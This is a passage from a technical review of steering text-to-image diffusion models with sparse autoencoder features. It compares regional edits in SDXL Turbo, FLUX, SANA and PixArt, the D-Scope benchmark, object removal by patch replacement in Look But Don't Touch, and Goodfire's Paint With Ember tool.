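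Late edits changed only minor texture, even at a strength of 40. The slides describe this as no effect on style, but the scores suggest a small effect. Similarity to the intended style increased in 78 percent of pictures, and in 85 percent for the cartoon feature, while random changes might be expected to increase it in about half.

### Style in one region

Tinaz and colleagues apply style features everywhere because they regard style as a global property of the image. This is reasonable for changing the style of a whole picture, but because the mask includes all 64 positions, the results don't show whether a style feature affects only the positions where it is added or spreads to others. No run in the main experiments or the appendices adds a style feature to only one region.

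A feature that is active everywhere can still act locally, so the nearly uniform heatmaps of some features don't show whether their effects are local. In SDXL Turbo, texture features mostly changed the area under the brush, so it is plausible that features for at least some aspects of style act locally.

The missing test could reuse most of the quadrant experiment's setup. An experimenter could add the cartoon feature to one quadrant during the middle steps, leave the other three alone and measure the change in all four. As a control, the experimenter could repeat this with a random direction of equal length.

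## Diffusion transformers: steering a chosen region in FLUX, SANA and PixArt

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) steered FLUX.1 by adding features inside a rectangle, but judged the results by eye. *D-Scope* measured the change outside a chosen object in 1,000 test cases on two smaller transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. On average, steering with a single feature moved the object towards the requested appearance. It also changed the rest of the picture, and the size of that change depended much more on the generator than on the kind of autoencoder.

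### How a transformer mixes the picture and the prompt

Unlike SDXL's U-Net, a diffusion transformer uses the same grid of image tokens in every layer, and each token can attend to all the others. FLUX has 57 layers, according to *ReFlex* (2025). If an experimenter adds a feature after layer 19, its effect can spread across the image in the remaining 38.

The models can also differ in how they take in the prompt. PixArt-α, a relative of Nitro-1-PixArt, uses cross-attention, as *DyDiT++* (2025) describes, so changes to the image do not alter the text vectors. FLUX joins the text and image tokens into one list and runs self-attention over all of it. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) calls this interaction bidirectional because text and image tokens draw on each other. *DifFRACT* (2026) says that in the first 19 layers, the double-stream blocks, text and image have separate weights and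 interact only through this joint attention. In the other 38, the single-stream blocks, they also share weights.

Joint attention lets an edit spread through the text tokens, a route that SDXL lacks. If an experimenter adds a stripe feature to the image tokens on a shirt, the text token for "shirt" can pick up the change in the next layer. In the layer after that, it can pass the change to every image token that attends to it. To block this route, the experimenter could record the text tokens at every layer of the unedited run and restore them at the same layers of the edited run. If the change outside the shirt shrank, the text tokens had carried part of it. Neither of the FLUX studies discussed here reports such a run.

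FLUX also condenses the prompt into a single vector that helps set the normalisation and gating inside its blocks (*SHIFT*, 2026). The prompt therefore still influences every image token after the experimenter adds a feature.

### A rectangle in FLUX.1

*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), an early study of diffusion transformers, trained autoencoders on all 28 layers of PixArt. To find features for a given concept, it averaged activations over the whole grid, which discarded information about location.

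Shabalin and colleagues kept the spatial grid and trained their autoencoders on 256-by-256-pixel images that FLUX.1 Schnell, the fast version of the model, generated in one step. They focused on layer 18, the last double-stream block, counting from zero. Most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, and at first more than 99 percent of the learned features were almost never active. Rescaling the activations so that all directions had equal variance reduced that share to below 30 percent.

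To steer, they add a decoder direction to every token in a rectangle:

$$y'_{ij} = y_{ij} + \mathbf{f}_\rho \quad\text{for } a \le i < b,\; c \le j < d.$$

They generated each example in seven denoising steps and added the feature in the first five, because adding it in all seven produced noticeable artefacts. The last two steps can smooth the join between the rectangle and its surroundings, but they can also spread the change beyond the rectangle. The study doesn't measure change outside the rectangle.

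Features often had the effect suggested by the examples that activated them most, provided the prompt was related. An anime-style feature worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what the earlier layers have already produced.

That explanation is plausible. "A person" doesn't rule out anime, but a short prompt that doesn't mention drawing usually gives a photograph, and in FLUX the style may already be fixed by layer 18. However, this is a test of one feature on two prompts, and adding the feature more strongly might have worked. Shabalin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on layer 9, and the explanation would be more convincing if an anime feature from that layer changed the picture for "A person".

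It is also unclear whether the feature's effect depends on what is inside the rectangle or on the whole scene. An experimenter could generate a photograph of a person beside a cartoon poster, adding the anime feature to the person in one run and to the poster in another. If only the poster changed, the effect would depend on what was already at that place. If both changed, having the word "cartoon" anywhere in the prompt might be enough for the feature to work.

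Subtracting a feature sometimes worked too, but it could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts. This may be because the prompt still reaches the image tokens in the remaining layers and can restore what the subtraction removed.

### Adding the feature at every later layer

Surkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, using the layer's update instead of the running total. They chose this layer because its activations had higher norms than those of other layers and their exploratory tests, such as switching layers off, all suggested that it strongly affected the picture. The autoencoder has 12,288 features, with at most 20 active at each position. Features learned from Schnell running in one step also worked when it ran in four steps, and in FLUX Dev, a slower version that they ran for 25 steps.

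To edit a picture, however, they add the feature to the output of every layer from 18 onward. This makes 39 additions per denoising step if they number all 57 layers from zero. They report high-quality results, which is a good reason to edit this way, but adding the feature at so many layers makes the edits a weaker test of location.

The later additions have fewer layers left in which to spread. After the last layer, FLUX converts each image token into its own patch of the output, so a feature added there can change only that patch within the denoising step. Suppose that adding a feature at layer 18 alone changes the picture by 20 inside the mask and 10 outside. If the later additions contribute another 60 inside and 10 outside, the ratio of inside to outside change rises from 2 to 4, and the feature looks twice as local even though its effect at layer 18 is the same.

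Repeated addition can also hide that a feature would fail if added only once. Later layers might cancel a single addition, but they are less likely to cancel a feature that the program keeps restoring. The autoencoder learned the direction from layer 18's update, so the same direction may have a different effect in layer 40. The published FLUX results are example pictures, without measurements inside and outside a mask. Adding the same feature with the same mask at layer 18 only would be a better test.

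### The D-Scope benchmark

*D-Scope* applies each direction at a single layer. Its 150 autoencoders, each with 18,432 features, cover two generators, five layers, three methods of keeping the features sparse and five ways of preparing the activations. The steering experiments use only the 30 autoencoders from layer 14, the middle of the five layers.

SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt each generate an image in one step. The study also uses features learned from SANA-Sprint to steer the SANA teacher, which takes more steps.

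The benchmark has 100 targets, 20 each for colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. Typical edits change a green dress to red, a wooden chair to metal, a plain shirt to striped, straight hair to curly, or a closed umbrella to open. Each target has ten contexts, which makes 1,000 cases, and the researchers run them with three sets of starting noise.

In each case the program first generates an unedited picture, and SAM 3, a segmentation model, outlines the object. The program then selects one feature by comparing the target description with image patches on which each feature is highly active. Direct selection uses the whole description, such as "red dress". Contrastive selection subtracts a reference, such as "dress", to emphasise the colour. Finally, the program generates the picture again from the same prompt and noise, with the update

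$$\mathbf{h}'_{t,p} = \mathbf{h}_{t,p} + M_p\,\alpha\,R(t)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{t,p}$ is the vector of token $p$ at denoising step $t$, $M_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1. $R(t)$ is the typical length of the model's vectors at that step, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The edit adds the same vector to every token on the object, whether or not the feature was active there. The program runs the edit at ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5. At the highest strength, the added vector is longer than a typical vector in the unedited model.

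The target gain is the increase in how well a crop around the object matches the description, as scored by SigLIP 2, a network that compares images with text. The crop is the object's bounding box, enlarged by 15 percent of its width and height on each side. Unless the picture's edge cuts it off, about 41 percent of the crop is outside the box, so changes just beyond the object can also raise the score. For the rest of the picture, the study averages LPIPS outside the mask, leaving out the 12-pixel margin around it.

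### Gain on the object and change outside it

Two reference methods help interpret the scores. One generates the picture from a prompt that describes the desired result. The other, called the dense reference, generates pictures from both prompts and takes the difference between their average activations on the object. It then adds this difference through the same mask, with the same choice of strengths. Unlike the single features, the dense reference needs the target picture before the edit.

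Each cell in the table gives the target gain, then the outside change, both multiplied by 1,000.

| Intervention | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, no mask | 37.9 / 392.8 | 36.4 / 289.6 | 39.3 / 421.1 |
| Dense reference | 38.8 / 147.4 | 29.0 / 59.5 | 34.8 / 219.2 |
| One feature, direct, mean of 15 dictionaries | 21.8 / 160.9 | 17.9 / 57.6 | 19.8 / 221.7 |
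| One feature, contrastive, mean of 15 dictionaries | 30.6 / 160.1 | 19.9 / 52.2 | 28.4 / 238.5 |
| One feature, contrastive, highest gain | 33.4 / 165.6 | 22.6 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 242.0 |

Two Nitro dictionaries tie for the highest gain, 22.6, and the table shows the one with less change outside the chosen region. The best dictionaries reach 86 percent of the dense reference's gain in both SANA models and 78 percent in Nitro, which is a strong result for a single feature chosen without seeing the target picture.

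For each unit of gain, the same features change more outside the chosen region than the dense reference does in all three models. In SANA-Sprint, the best dictionary produces about 5.0 units of outside change per unit of gain, compared with 3.8 for the dense reference. The figures are 2.4 and 2.1 in Nitro, and 8.1 and 6.3 in the teacher. These are ratios of averages, so they may not hold in individual cases.

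The mask confines the edits to some extent. With contrastive selection, the change outside the mask is 41 percent of what a new prompt causes in SANA-Sprint, 18 percent in Nitro and 57 percent in the teacher. But a new prompt can rearrange the whole scene, so causing less change than that doesn't show that a feature is local.

Averaging each kind of autoencoder over its five input settings shows how little the choice affects the outside change. The L1 autoencoders penalise the total activation, the TopK ones keep the 64 highest scores, and the JumpReLU ones learn a threshold for each feature. These are the results with contrastive selection:

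| Autoencoder | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 31.6 / 167.6 | 22.2 / 53.2 | 29.3 / 246.9 |
| TopK | 31.5 / 155.8 | 18.7 / 51.7 | 28.7 / 235.1 |
| JumpReLU | 28.7 / 157.0 | 18.7 / 51.8 | 27.2 / 233.5 |

The change outside the mask differs by less than 10 percent between kinds of autoencoder in the same generator, but it is about three times as large in SANA-Sprint as in Nitro. Much of this change may therefore be the generator's response to any addition of this size at layer 14. The benchmark does not include random directions, which would help check this. Part of the difference between the two generators might come from Nitro's grid, which is twice as fine in each dimension and so lets its masks follow an object's outline more closely.

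The SANA teacher is a useful comparison because it uses the same features as SANA-Sprint. With contrastive selection, the average change outside the region is 49 percent higher in the teacher than in SANA-Sprint, although the target gain is slightly lower. Switching to a new prompt changes the area outside the region only 7 percent more in the teacher, so the teacher isn't simply more sensitive to everything. This fits the idea that repeated denoising steps spread a local change. But the two models also have different weights, and the program chooses the strengths separately for each.

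Contrastive selection increased the average gain for every dictionary in all three models, but its effect on the outside change was inconsistent. The outside change fell for 8 of the 15 dictionaries in SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 in Nitro, but rose for all 15 in the teacher. The researchers suggest that this happens because the method selects features by what activates them, whereas their effect on the rest of the picture depends on their decoder directions. SANA-Sprint and the teacher received the same features, so the result also suggests that how local a feature's effect is depends partly on the model it is used in.

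### What an object mask can test

The benchmark takes its mask from the object, so it doesn't test whether a feature acts where its heatmap is bright. A red-cloth feature may be inactive on a green dress, active on part of it, or active on a red curtain behind it. In all three cases, the program adds the feature to the whole dress. The benchmark therefore reports a single average over additions where the feature is active and additions where it is inactive.

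The researchers could still use the existing runs to help separate these cases. They could measure how much of the feature's activation in the unedited picture falls inside the object mask, then compare the change outside the mask in cases with high and low overlap.

Some edits also need to change pixels outside the original object. If an edit successfully opens a closed umbrella, the mask stays the size of the closed one, so part of the open umbrella counts as outside change. *D-Scope* found state and geometry harder to steer than colour or texture. It breaks down target gain by category, but not outside change, so we can't tell from the averages how much of the spread comes from edits like this.

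The study also doesn't measure how much the picture changes inside the mask. The SigLIP gain measures only how much better the crop matches a description. An outside LPIPS of 0.16 would suggest a fairly local edit if the inside value were 0.60, but a widespread one if it were 0.20. LPIPS already produces a map of the whole picture, so reporting the inside average would require no new images.

### Choosing the strength by target gain

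For each case and noise sample, the program chooses the strength with the highest target gain and reports the outside change in that picture. It uses the outside change only to break exact ties in target gain, so it can choose a picture with a slightly higher gain on the object but far more change elsewhere.

In the dress example from *D-Scope*, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change without increasing the target gain, so the rule would select the lower strength. But if the gains had been 30.0 and 30.1 on the table's scale, with outside changes of 100 and 190, the program would have selected the second picture and recorded 190, although the first would have looked almost as successful. The outside changes in the tables may therefore be higher than necessary.

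The rule can also inflate the gains. If a direction had no useful effect and its ten pictures had independent random gains with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the best of the ten would average about 15. Neighbouring strengths produce similar pictures, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the lowest average gain in the benchmark is only 13.8. The dense reference benefits from the same selection, so the 86 percent figure is less vulnerable to this inflation than the gains themselves. The benchmark also uses SigLIP 2 to choose the feature and the strength and to score the result, which gives a direction that suits this particular network an advantage at every stage.

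A better measure of spread would use the lowest strength that reaches, say, 90 percent of the highest gain. The researchers could also compare features at equal gain. Either method would keep the last few points of SigLIP score from determining how local a feature looks.

### Style suppression where the feature is active

The style-suppression experiments in the appendix come closer to testing the heatmap, because the program changes only the tokens where the style feature's activation exceeds a threshold. It multiplies that activation by a negative number, which removes the style and also pushes in the opposite direction.

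The size of that negative number is the feature's average activation over all tokens in pictures of the target style, including tokens where the activation is zero. In an invented example, a feature with an activation of 10 at every token has an average of 10, so the program multiplies each 10 by −10 to get −100. If the activation is 10 at only 5 percent of tokens and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.5, so the program multiplies each 10 by −0.5 to get −5. A feature with a small heatmap therefore receives a much weaker intervention, even at tokens where it is just as active.

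For each generator, the researchers report the dictionary that suppressed styles best while keeping average accuracy on other styles and on objects at 90 percent or more. A classifier no longer recognised the target style in 44.0 percent of Nitro's pictures and 53.8 percent of SANA-Sprint's. The rate varied greatly between styles. For mosaic, it was 100 percent in SANA-Sprint and 32.5 percent in Nitro, and for neon lines, it was 2.5 percent in SANA-Sprint and 90 percent in Nitro.

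The mismatched interventions, which use another style's feature, appear to have had almost no effect in SANA-Sprint. The classifier failed to recognise the style exactly as often as it did in the unedited pictures, both overall (3.5 percent) and for each of the ten styles. This fits the suspicion that the mismatched features rarely exceeded their thresholds.

All the scores describe whole pictures, so they can't show where the style disappeared. The feature may have exceeded its threshold almost everywhere, so that the style was removed at each token directly. Or the program may have changed only a few tokens, and the effect spread to the rest. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to report the fraction of tokens above the threshold and measure how much the picture changed at the tokens below it.

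## Removing an object at the patches where its features fire

*Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano and colleagues, June 2026) offers a more informative comparison for objects than the style-suppression runs in *D-Scope*. It used feature activations to mark the patches that contain an object, such as a horse, and tried two interventions there. Pushing strongly against the horse's features damaged the picture, while a weak push left the horse in place. Overwriting the marked patches with vectors from elsewhere in the same picture removed most objects with much less damage.

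### From a score to a mask

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles that tests methods for removing a chosen object or style from a generator. The autoencoders take as input the vectors leaving the block up.1.1, which has a 16 by 16 grid of positions.

To find an object's features, the program uses a score from *SAeUron*, an earlier method for removing concepts with an autoencoder. Like the RIEBench score, it compares shares of the total activation, subtracting the feature's share in other pictures from its share in pictures of the object. The program computes the score separately for each denoising step. Unlike the RIEBench score, it averages over whole pictures, so a feature could score well for horses by being active on the meadow behind them. However, the heatmaps of high-scoring features mostly fall on the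 object, which suggests that most of these features respond to the object rather than its background.

The three autoencoders trained for this generator differ in how they assign features to objects. SAeUron's autoencoder learns without labels, and the method selects an average of about 1.9 features per object. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) wanted a single feature for each object. They assigned each object its highest-scoring feature in a trained autoencoder, then continued training with a loss that rewards this feature for being active in pictures of the object. For flowers, the highest score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. The labels come from the prompts, so every patch of a flower picture, including the background, counts as "flowers". The third autoencoder, G-SAE, also learns from labelled concepts. Härle and colleagues developed it for language models, and Cassano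 and colleagues adapted it for this generator.

A position enters the mask if any of the object's features is more active there than $\mu_n(\mathcal D)$, its average over all the validation pictures:

$$M_{ij} = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad z_{ij,n} > \mu_n(\mathcal D) \text{ for at least one selected } n.$$

This threshold is low because the average includes pictures without the object and patches where the feature is off. If a feature has an activation of 10 at 2 percent of all patches and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.2, so any activation above 0.2 passes the threshold.

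In the published examples, the mask is scattered in the early steps and tightens around the object as the picture takes shape. Cassano and colleagues judge this by eye and do not compare the masks with a segmentation model's, so they have no overlap score like the one Tinaz and colleagues computed. There is some indirect evidence that the masks are accurate. When the program looked for one object in pictures of another, such as a horse in pictures of cats, and overwrote whatever it marked, a classifier still recognised the object actually pictured more than 95 percent of the time.

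### Pushing against the features

SAeUron and SAEmnesia suppress an object by changing the activations of its features wherever they exceed the threshold:

$$z'_{ij,n} = \gamma\,\mu_n(\mathcal D_c)\,z_{ij,n}.$$

Here $\mu_n(\mathcal D_c)$ is the feature's average activation in pictures of object $c$. This is the rule that *D-Scope* uses for styles, with an extra multiplier $\gamma$ that the researchers tune for each object, trying values from −1 to −30. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in pictures of horses and has an activation of 4 at some patch. With $\gamma = -15$, the new activation is −30, which is 34 lower. Setting $\gamma = 0$, which they don't try, would remove the feature exactly and lower the activation by only 4.

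For G-SAE and for the SDXL Turbo autoencoder of Surkov and colleagues, the program instead subtracts a fixed multiple of the decoder direction at every marked position. The printed formula subtracts a negative multiple, which would add the feature. This is probably a notation error, since the intervention removes most objects when it uses G-SAE.

To see what these edits do to the activations, Cassano and colleagues generated one picture of each object and compared the vectors at the marked patches before and after suppression. Most unmodified vectors had a length of around 100, but some altered ones reached 1,000. The table gives the share of individual values, and of vector lengths, that fell outside the original distribution at the median multiplier. The last column gives the share of pictures in a separate test that had visible artefacts after suppression.

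| Autoencoder | Values outside | Lengths outside | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Suppression clearly produces vectors that the generator doesn't normally produce, but it is less clear how closely this is tied to the visible damage, because G-SAE has the fewest artefacts even though almost none of its vectors have a normal length. The median multiplier may also overstate the strength of the usual intervention. According to the caption, it comes from the range of multipliers tried, which would make it −15 for SAEmnesia, but Cassano and colleagues (2025) chose a weaker multiplier for 18 of the 20 objects, most often −5.

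The artefact rates come from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model instructed to reject a picture if it contains a large patch that breaks with the surrounding style, is mostly one flat colour, or shows a ghostly shape on a flat background. It rejected only 2 percent of unmodified pictures from Stable Diffusion and 1 percent of those from SDXL Turbo.

Human judgements suggest that Qwen2-VL underestimates the damage. On a subset of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 people saw artefacts in 90.7 percent of those edited with SAEmnesia, whereas Qwen2-VL rejected 39.5 percent. Neither judgement includes the artefact's location, so we can't tell from these rates whether the damage stayed at the marked patches.

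### Copying a patch from elsewhere in the picture

Cassano and colleagues call their alternative patch embedding replacement, where a patch embedding is the vector at one grid position. At each denoising step, the program runs the encoder and marks the positions where the object's features exceed their threshold. It can then widen the mask by $p$ positions in every direction. For each marked position, it picks an unmarked position at random and copies that position's vector:

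$$h'_{ij} = \begin{cases} h_{i'j'} & \text{if } M_{ij}=1\\ h_{ij} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $(i',j')$ is the randomly chosen position. If a horse stands in a field, most of the copied vectors will come from grass and sky. The network then continues from the altered grid. The decoder plays no part, and there is no multiplier to tune. In the rare case that the mask covers the whole grid, the program uses random noise instead.

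The paper claims that this guarantees normal activations, because the generator produced every vector in the same pass. Each vector is normal on its own, but their arrangement can still be unusual. In SDXL Turbo, a vector contains information about its row and column. If the same holds here, a vector copied from the corner to the centre still contains the corner's position. The paper compares the replacement vectors with all the vectors in the grid and finds only a small shift, but this comparison doesn't test how the vectors are arranged.

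UnlearnCanvas measures three percentages. "Removed" is the share of pictures of the target object in which a classifier no longer recognises it. "Other objects" and "styles" are the shares that the classifier still recognises correctly. The replacement runs widen the mask by one position.

| Autoencoder and intervention | Removed | Other objects | Styles | Average | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
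| SAeUron, suppression | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 93.45 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE, suppression | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE, replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo, suppression | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 49.74 | 61.0 |
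| SDXL Turbo, replacement | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 50.24 | 8.0 |

The best average, 95.33 percent, is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia's, the best earlier result for removing objects with an autoencoder. But this compares replacement using one autoencoder with suppression using another. With the same autoencoder, replacement raises the average by 2.1 points for SAeUron, 1.9 for SAEmnesia and 5.4 for G-SAE, while the artefact rates differ far more.

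Suppression usually makes the object unrecognisable, at least at the multipliers the researchers chose. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, it scores slightly higher on removal than replacement does. But the classifier also counts a removal as successful when the picture is so damaged that nothing in it is recognisable. Such pictures probably account for some of SAEmnesia's 94.65 percent.

People's preferences fit this explanation. In 1,183 comparisons between SAEmnesia's suppression and replacement, people preferred the replacement picture 75 percent of the time and the suppressed one 4 percent. They rated both as bad in another 20 percent of comparisons.

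The improvement also varied between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate for birds fell from 98.0 to 3.9 percent, but for dogs it fell only from 56.9 to 52.9, and for humans it stayed at 31.4. The improvement varied with SAEmnesia's features too, and the researchers attribute that variation to how well the features detect each object.

Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4's output tests these interventions on more realistic pictures. Across 4,703 pictures, a detector found 743 exposed body parts without intervention, 47 after suppressing one SAEmnesia feature and 27 after replacement. The artefact rate was 98 percent for suppression and 39.7 percent for replacement. Here too, suppression may have lowered the count partly by ruining the pictures.

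In SDXL Turbo, neither intervention removes many objects. Cassano and colleagues (2025) point out that leaving the generator alone would by definition score 0 on removal and 100 on other objects, an average of 50. Both methods are within half a point of that average. Replacement may therefore produce few artefacts partly because it changes little.

One likely reason is the choice of block, up.0.1, which mainly controls colour and texture. The autoencoder also reads only that block's update. If the program replaces only the update, whatever earlier blocks added at those patches remains. The classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures, so their scores for SDXL Turbo pictures are rough.

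### What a wider mask adds

Unless the mask is widened, replacement with SAeUron's features removes only about half of the objects. The table shows how removal changes as Cassano and colleagues widen the mask. The number after the slash is the share of other objects still recognised.

| Autoencoder | No widening | One position | Two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 49.12 / 95.57 | 85.37 / 81.14 | 88.82 / 84.57 |
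| SAEmnesia | 77.84 / 95.73 | 91.37 / 91.92 | 93.92 / 85.16 |
| G-SAE | 93.33 / 95.39 | 94.02 / 96.11 | 91.72 / 84.61 |

The researchers' explanation is that information about an object spreads into neighbouring patches. The gain for SAeUron and SAEmnesia suggests that some of the content needed to draw the object lies outside the active patches. But that content could be either beyond the object's edge or inside the object, in gaps in the heatmap.

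The differences between autoencoders suggest that gaps in where the features fire are a large part of the reason widening helps. All three autoencoders use activations from the same block of the same generator, so the object's content should extend equally far in all three. Yet widening by one position adds 36 points for SAeUron and less than one for G-SAE. Cassano and colleagues (2025) also found that the best single feature of an autoencoder trained without labels covered objects incompletely. G-SAE may already mark more of the object, or more of the picture, before widening.

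Another test gives some evidence that information about the object spreads beyond the active patches. When the researchers copied vectors from the nearest unmarked position instead of a random one, removal with SAEmnesia's features fell from 77.84 to 59.51 percent. The nearest vectors may still contain part of the horse, so copying them would put it back. Or they may only preserve the surrounding colours and textures well enough for the network to complete the shape.

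Widening also replaces much more of the picture. If widening includes diagonal neighbours, a four-by-four block of marked positions grows from 16 positions to 36 after one step and 64 after two, a quarter of the grid. Some of the gain could come from the larger area alone. To check this, an experimenter could add the same number of positions far from the object and see whether removal improves as much.

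### Why replacement tests the place and not the feature

Replacing a vector removes the horse feature along with everything else the generator has stored at that position, including the object's colour and outline, the lighting and the background. If the horse disappears, something in the marked vectors was needed to draw it, but the experiment can't show that the needed part was the feature. A mask from a segmentation model would give the same result if it covered the same patches.

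Replacement removes much more than a single block contributes. In preliminary experiments for *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja bypassed all of up.1.1, passing its input through unchanged, and the objects were degraded but still visible. Replacing the vectors that leave the same block makes most of the objects disappear, presumably because those vectors also contain what earlier layers have added. Replacing the whole vector is therefore a much broader intervention than suppressing one or two features, even with the same mask.

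Removal seems to depend more on losing the old vectors than on what replaces them. With SAEmnesia's features and no widening, filling the marked patches with Gaussian noise gave an average score of 89.86 percent, against 90.95 percent for copied vectors. Cassano and colleagues don't report an artefact rate for noise, which would directly test whether normal activations keep the picture clean.

Even the claim that the places matter needs some care, because the experiment doesn't test one fixed place. The program computes a new mask at every denoising step, so if the horse starts to form again somewhere else, its features become active there and the program overwrites that area too. This helps with removal, and may avoid the failure in RIEBench where a deleted laptop reappeared elsewhere. The researchers also report no run with a same-sized mask away from the object, so we don't know how often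 overwriting that much of the picture would by itself hide a horse.

### Was the push too strong, or the dictionary too poor?

Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features "are not inherently suitable as control knobs for steering". Researchers had similarly reported that features in language models can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering it. But suppression could also have failed because the intervention was too strong, or because these autoencoders did not isolate the right directions.

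There is good reason to suspect that the multipliers were too strong. The benchmark's scores don't penalise artefacts, so tuning on them can favour a multiplier that ruins the picture over one that leaves the object faintly visible. The first version of *SAeUron* lists multipliers that average −12.45, with −1 for towers and waterfalls. The later comparison by Cassano and colleagues (2025) uses SAeUron multipliers that average −21.25, with −20 for towers and −30 for waterfalls. The average benchmark score was slightly higher in the first version, at 83.69 percent against 82.29. *Look But Don't Touch* repeats the later scores, so its artefact rate for SAeUron probably comes from the stronger settings.

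In its example pictures, the SAEmnesia paper applies a multiplier of −1 only in the last 25 denoising steps, to reduce artefacts. The objects disappear and the style remains. Late suppression can therefore remove some objects cleanly, but we can't estimate how often from a few selected pictures.

But strength probably doesn't explain all the artefacts. For horses, the weaker multipliers left the animal visible, so a weaker push would not have removed it. SAEmnesia's multipliers are on average less than a third of SAeUron's, but its artefact rate is only seven points lower. That comparison is imperfect because the rule also multiplies by the feature's activation, and SAEmnesia's training makes the chosen features more active, so its smaller multipliers may produce pushes of similar size.

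Removal also depends on the quality of the dictionary. SAeUron's autoencoder for this block leaves 18.1 percent of the variance unexplained, and an object can be split between several features, so suppressing two of them may leave others active. Giving each object its own feature raised removal from 87.16 to 94.65 percent. In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, the same change raised removal from 13.92 to 63.63 percent, but the classifier then recognised only 45.15 percent of the other objects. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead trains the autoencoder to keep the activation patterns of different concepts apart.

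Better features have so far improved removal more than they have reduced damage. G-SAE and SAEmnesia both learned from labels, but suppression still produced artefacts in 43 percent of pictures with G-SAE and 50 percent with SAEmnesia.

Reconstruction error could have added to the damage in some runs. SAeUron keeps the part of each vector that its autoencoder can't reconstruct and adds it back after the edit. The formula in *Look But Don't Touch* leaves this part out. If the program follows the formula, some of the artefacts attributed to suppression come from the autoencoder's errors. This can't explain any damage in the G-SAE or SDXL Turbo runs, where the program edits the original vector directly.

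Methods without an autoencoder have similar problems. *RASteer* (2026), which needs no training, takes a direction for the unwanted concept, removes the parts shared with concepts that should stay, and steers less strongly when the overlap is large. In its pictures of Snoopy, one scene is clean, but others still contain face-like remnants and texture artefacts. *PEAK* (2026) uses sparse features to guide changes to the model's weights instead of steering activations during generation.

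The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in *Look But Don't Touch*. With these autoencoders, suppressing features strongly enough to hide an object from a classifier often damages the picture. It is still unknown whether the features help to draw the object at the patches where they are active, because none of the reported runs sets their activations there to exactly zero. If such a run made the horse fade without artefacts, much of the apparent gap between detecting an object and controlling it would be due to how strongly the features were suppressed.

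## Paint With Ember: features for position and for relations between subjects

The features in those removal experiments were mostly active on a visible object, such as a horse. Other features have an equally sharp heatmap but may not correspond to anything visible where they are active. In SDXL Turbo, one is active only in the four corners of the picture. Another makes two animals fight when a user paints it in the space between them. Both come from *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), in which the interpretability company Goodfire presents a tool called Paint With Ember. The publication includes examples but no effect maps, so what these features do is still partly a guess.

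### A canvas in place of a prompt

The tool's canvas is the 16 by 16 grid of down.2.1, the "composition" block. When a user paints a concept onto part of the canvas, the program sets the block's activations at those positions. The tool's autoencoder has 10,240 features, twice as many as the one Surkov and colleagues trained for the same block. The number of active features varies by position and averages ten.

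A picture can have hundreds of active features, too many for a user to handle one by one, so the program groups them into factors. It puts the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row for each of the 256 positions and one column for each feature, and approximates it by two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$A \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a factor, a weighted mixture of features. The matching column of $W$ gives the factor's strength at every position. Goodfire finds that three to eight factors usually work best. In one picture, three factors correspond to the background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. Painting, dragging or erasing a concept changes $W$, and turning a sailboat into a ship with large sails changes $H$. The program computes new factors for each picture, but the features stay the same.

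Factors are convenient for painting but unsuitable for testing a single heatmap, because each can change many features at once. For example, a "cat head" factor produced a cat's head, but its strongest feature alone did not. A feature may therefore fail to produce its object simply because the features that usually accompany it are missing.

### Features that mark a place

Feature 770 is active only in the four corners, and feature 6214 only along the top border. Goodfire suggests that the model uses these features' directions to encode position. Surkov and colleagues list similar features in mid.0. Feature 473 is active mostly on the image border, 5102 along the left edge of the main object, 4235 on the left part of faces and 4755 on their lower right. The locations of the last three are relative to the subject rather than the frame, so if a face moved across the picture, the active area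 of 4235 should move with it.

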